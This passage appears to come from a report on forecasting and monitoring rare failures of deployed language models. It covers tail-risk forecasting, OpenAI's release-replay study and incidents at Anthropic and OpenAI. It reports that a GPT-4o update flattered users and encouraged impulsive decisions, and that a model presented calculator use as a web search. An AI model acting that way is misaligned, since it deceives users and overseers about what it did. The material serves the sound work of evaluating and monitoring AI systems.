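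On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an excessive refund, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. The value of −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and repeating that factor gives the remaining rows:

| Messages | −ln p | Chance of an excessive refund for the riskiest message |
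|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Less risky messages can also cause failures when there are enough of them. A million messages, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, would cause about 100, even though no single message looks dangerous.

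Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

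The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. Most of these large errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where being off by a large factor makes little absolute difference. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

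In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test and drew requests from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt. The method is also expensive for a shop whose hosted model returns no token probabilities, because the shop must run the same message tens of thousands of times to measure a chance of one in 10,000 directly. It can save some of this cost by dropping messages that look safe after a few runs.

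Later work has looked for estimates that need less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion by breaking a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a one in ten chance of following from the one before, the whole event has a one in a million chance, but each stage is common enough to measure.

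*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for 70 percent of a set of 7,725 queries, based on the other 30 percent. But the set contains only 309 distinct queries, each worded 25 ways. If the random split put wordings of the same query in both parts, the test was easier than forecasting new queries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, including two frontier models, would use extreme amounts of computing resources. It points out that a search for the worst possible prompt can show how a model fails, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that a small test better predicts its worst failures.

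### Rehearsing a release

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with the rates after release. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Another model checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers was the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team committed to its main predictions before looking at the real rates.

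OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often a model would misbehave, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54 percent of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. OpenAI had chosen those prompts because earlier models failed on them, so they are not typical of what users send.

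A forecast that assumed no change in rates was harder to beat. The replay method was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories but no better overall, partly because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay had the smaller error in 8.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from the test software. Most of the largest errors came from that software. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about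 2.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. With a million requests a day, the refund service would fail five times a day at that rate.

The shop can test its own upgrades in the same way before release. It can send last month's messages to the new model with the payment tool disconnected, compare the new model's actions with the old model's, and have clerks grade a sample. Testing an agent also requires realistic tool results. For programming agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing a real and an imitated transcript mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original transcript, the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the judge made that mistake 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent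 expected from guessing.

### Predicting which answers will fail

A forecast of the failure rate does not identify which messages will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict success on individual tasks from what each task demands. A language model rates each task on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and how unusual the task is. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. A small statistical model then learns to predict from these ratings whether a given language model will succeed at a task.

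The study covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It again used AUROC to measure how well the predictions separate successes from failures. A benchmark average gives every question the same prediction, so it scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

| What the predictor had not seen | Task ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The type of task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
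| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings worked better on unfamiliar material, and the predicted probabilities stayed within an average of about 4 percentage points of the actual success rates on new benchmarks. But the predictions weakened most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that *Nature* has since published the study, though the models in the 2025 version are now old.

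A failure predictor is useful when failures are common. One with an AUROC of 0.84 might flag 40 percent of failures and 5 percent of successes. If 12 percent of a million records were wrong, it would flag 92,000 for clerks to review, and about half of those would be wrong. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, clerks would review about 50,000 records to find 40 failures. At 3 dollars per review and 40 dollars per failure, the reviews would cost 150,000 dollars and prevent 1,600 dollars of losses.

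### Why behaviour changes after launch

Many programs request a model by an alias, a general name such as "gpt-4o" that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. A pinned name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one version. Mahmoudi and colleagues found unpinned models in 72 of the 200 open-source systems they studied.

Pinning a model to a named version may not keep its behaviour constant. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change without a new version name. They cite a review of 18 studies that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results, although random variation between runs could explain some of the differences. Pinning also stops working when the supplier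 retires the version.

The software around the model changes too. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a single release than between successive releases. Updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of the variation within a release. Test results from launch week can therefore go out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

### Serving faults at Anthropic, 2025

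In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives most of the dates:

| Fault | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; fixed on 4 September |
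| Wrong server setting | Nonsensical tokens became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The sampler sometimes dropped the most probable token | Almost two weeks for Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The routing error initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was distributed made the error more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16 percent of requests. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *a postmortem of three recent issues*, about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

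In 2025, customer complaints, rather than Anthropic's own checks, revealed faults in Claude. The company normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group first. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The complaints formed no clear pattern because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company added another model to the list of those affected on 12 September, after the first fixes.

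Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the faults lay outside the model. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them in more places, including on the live service. InfoQ also quotes a programmer who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A test checking that the sampler never drops the top-scored token could have caught the compiler bug, at least under the conditions that triggered it.

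### OpenAI's sycophantic update, 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

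The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the positive user data than to the testers' impressions.

Within two days of the release, user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI first changed the model's hidden instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release even when test results are good.

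The small trial measured whether users liked the answers, so it could not reveal this problem. The refund service's operators could make the same mistake if they judged a new model by customer satisfaction, since customers who receive money they are not owed are likely to be satisfied.

### Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic had a similar series of problems in spring 2026, this time in its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

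| Change | What it had passed | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, 4 March | Internal evaluations, which showed slightly worse answers but much shorter waits | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, 26 March | Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short, 16 April | Several weeks of internal testing | 4 |

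Because of a bug in the second change, the software deleted the old reasoning on every later turn instead of just once, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

The investigation began with complaints from users. Engineers then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and found that one line, the third change, had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. That evaluation could have caught the problem before release, but Anthropic had not run it. The API was unaffected, so a refund service that used Claude directly would not have had these problems.

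These accounts do not show how often testing fails. Companies rarely publish a report about a fault that their tests caught.

### What operators can do

The evidence for the usual precautions comes mostly from incidents like these and from OpenAI's replay study, not from controlled comparisons. Pinning the model version prevents unannounced switches to a newer model and lets the shop choose when to upgrade. The shop should still rerun its tests regularly, because pinning does not protect against faults in how the model is served.

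A regression suite works best as two separate sets. The first contains saved failures and shows whether old mistakes have returned. Such cases predict overall failure rates poorly, as OpenAI's difficult prompts show, so the second set should be a large random sample of recent messages. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 88 to 85 percent takes about 2,000 messages for each version if the samples are independent, but usually fewer if both versions run on the same messages.

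In a staged release, the shop gives the new version a small share of traffic first. If that share is 1 percent, or 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces one failure a day. If the new version doubles that rate, the shop needs about ten days to find out. It would expect 20 failures in that time instead of 10, and an alarm set at 16 failures would detect the change 84 percent of the time. A tenfold increase would usually show within a day. The small share of traffic limits the harm even when detection is slow, since the doubled rate causes one extra failure a day at this stage and 100 after a full release. These figures assume that the shop recognises every failure.

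Alerts that rely on grading a sample of records can miss small faults. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and usually fails on 100 of them. If a routing error like Anthropic's raised the failure rate to 1 percent on 0.8 percent of requests, total failures would rise to about 179 a day. Clerks grading 10,000 random records a day would see fewer than two failures on average, compared with the usual one. If the error spread to 16 percent of requests, they would see about 17.

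Complaints can reveal failures faster because customers check nearly every answer. If one in five affected customers complains, the shop normally gets 20 complaints a day, and it would get 40 if failures doubled. An alarm set at 29 complaints a day would catch the change on the first day about 97 percent of the time and would go off falsely on roughly 3 percent of normal days. This may be why users noticed the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies did. Vinay also expects users to notice falling quality long before monitoring systems detect it.

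Complaints reveal only some kinds of failure. Customers who wrongly receive a refund will rarely write in, so the shop also needs to audit a sample of payments. Automatically tracking refunds, denials, average amounts and rejected records can give an early warning. With a million requests a day, a rise in denials from 15.0 to 15.2 percent is far too large to be chance, although it could reflect a change in the customers' messages.

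To investigate an alert, the shop needs to be able to replay the request, so its logs must include the message, the order details, the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and every tool result. A replay on an ordinary server may not give the same answer, so engineers should run each request several times. The shop also has to decide in advance who may read customers' messages during an investigation, since Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its own search.

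Rollback, or restoring the previous version, limits how long a fault lasts. The shop can restore its own prompt within minutes if it has kept the old one. It cannot repair a supplier's servers, and it can return to an older model only until the supplier retires that model. In the meantime, the shop could send requests to another supplier's model if it had already tested that model on the same messages. If failures have doubled from 100 to 200 a day and each costs 40 dollars, every day of delay costs the shop another 4,000 dollars.
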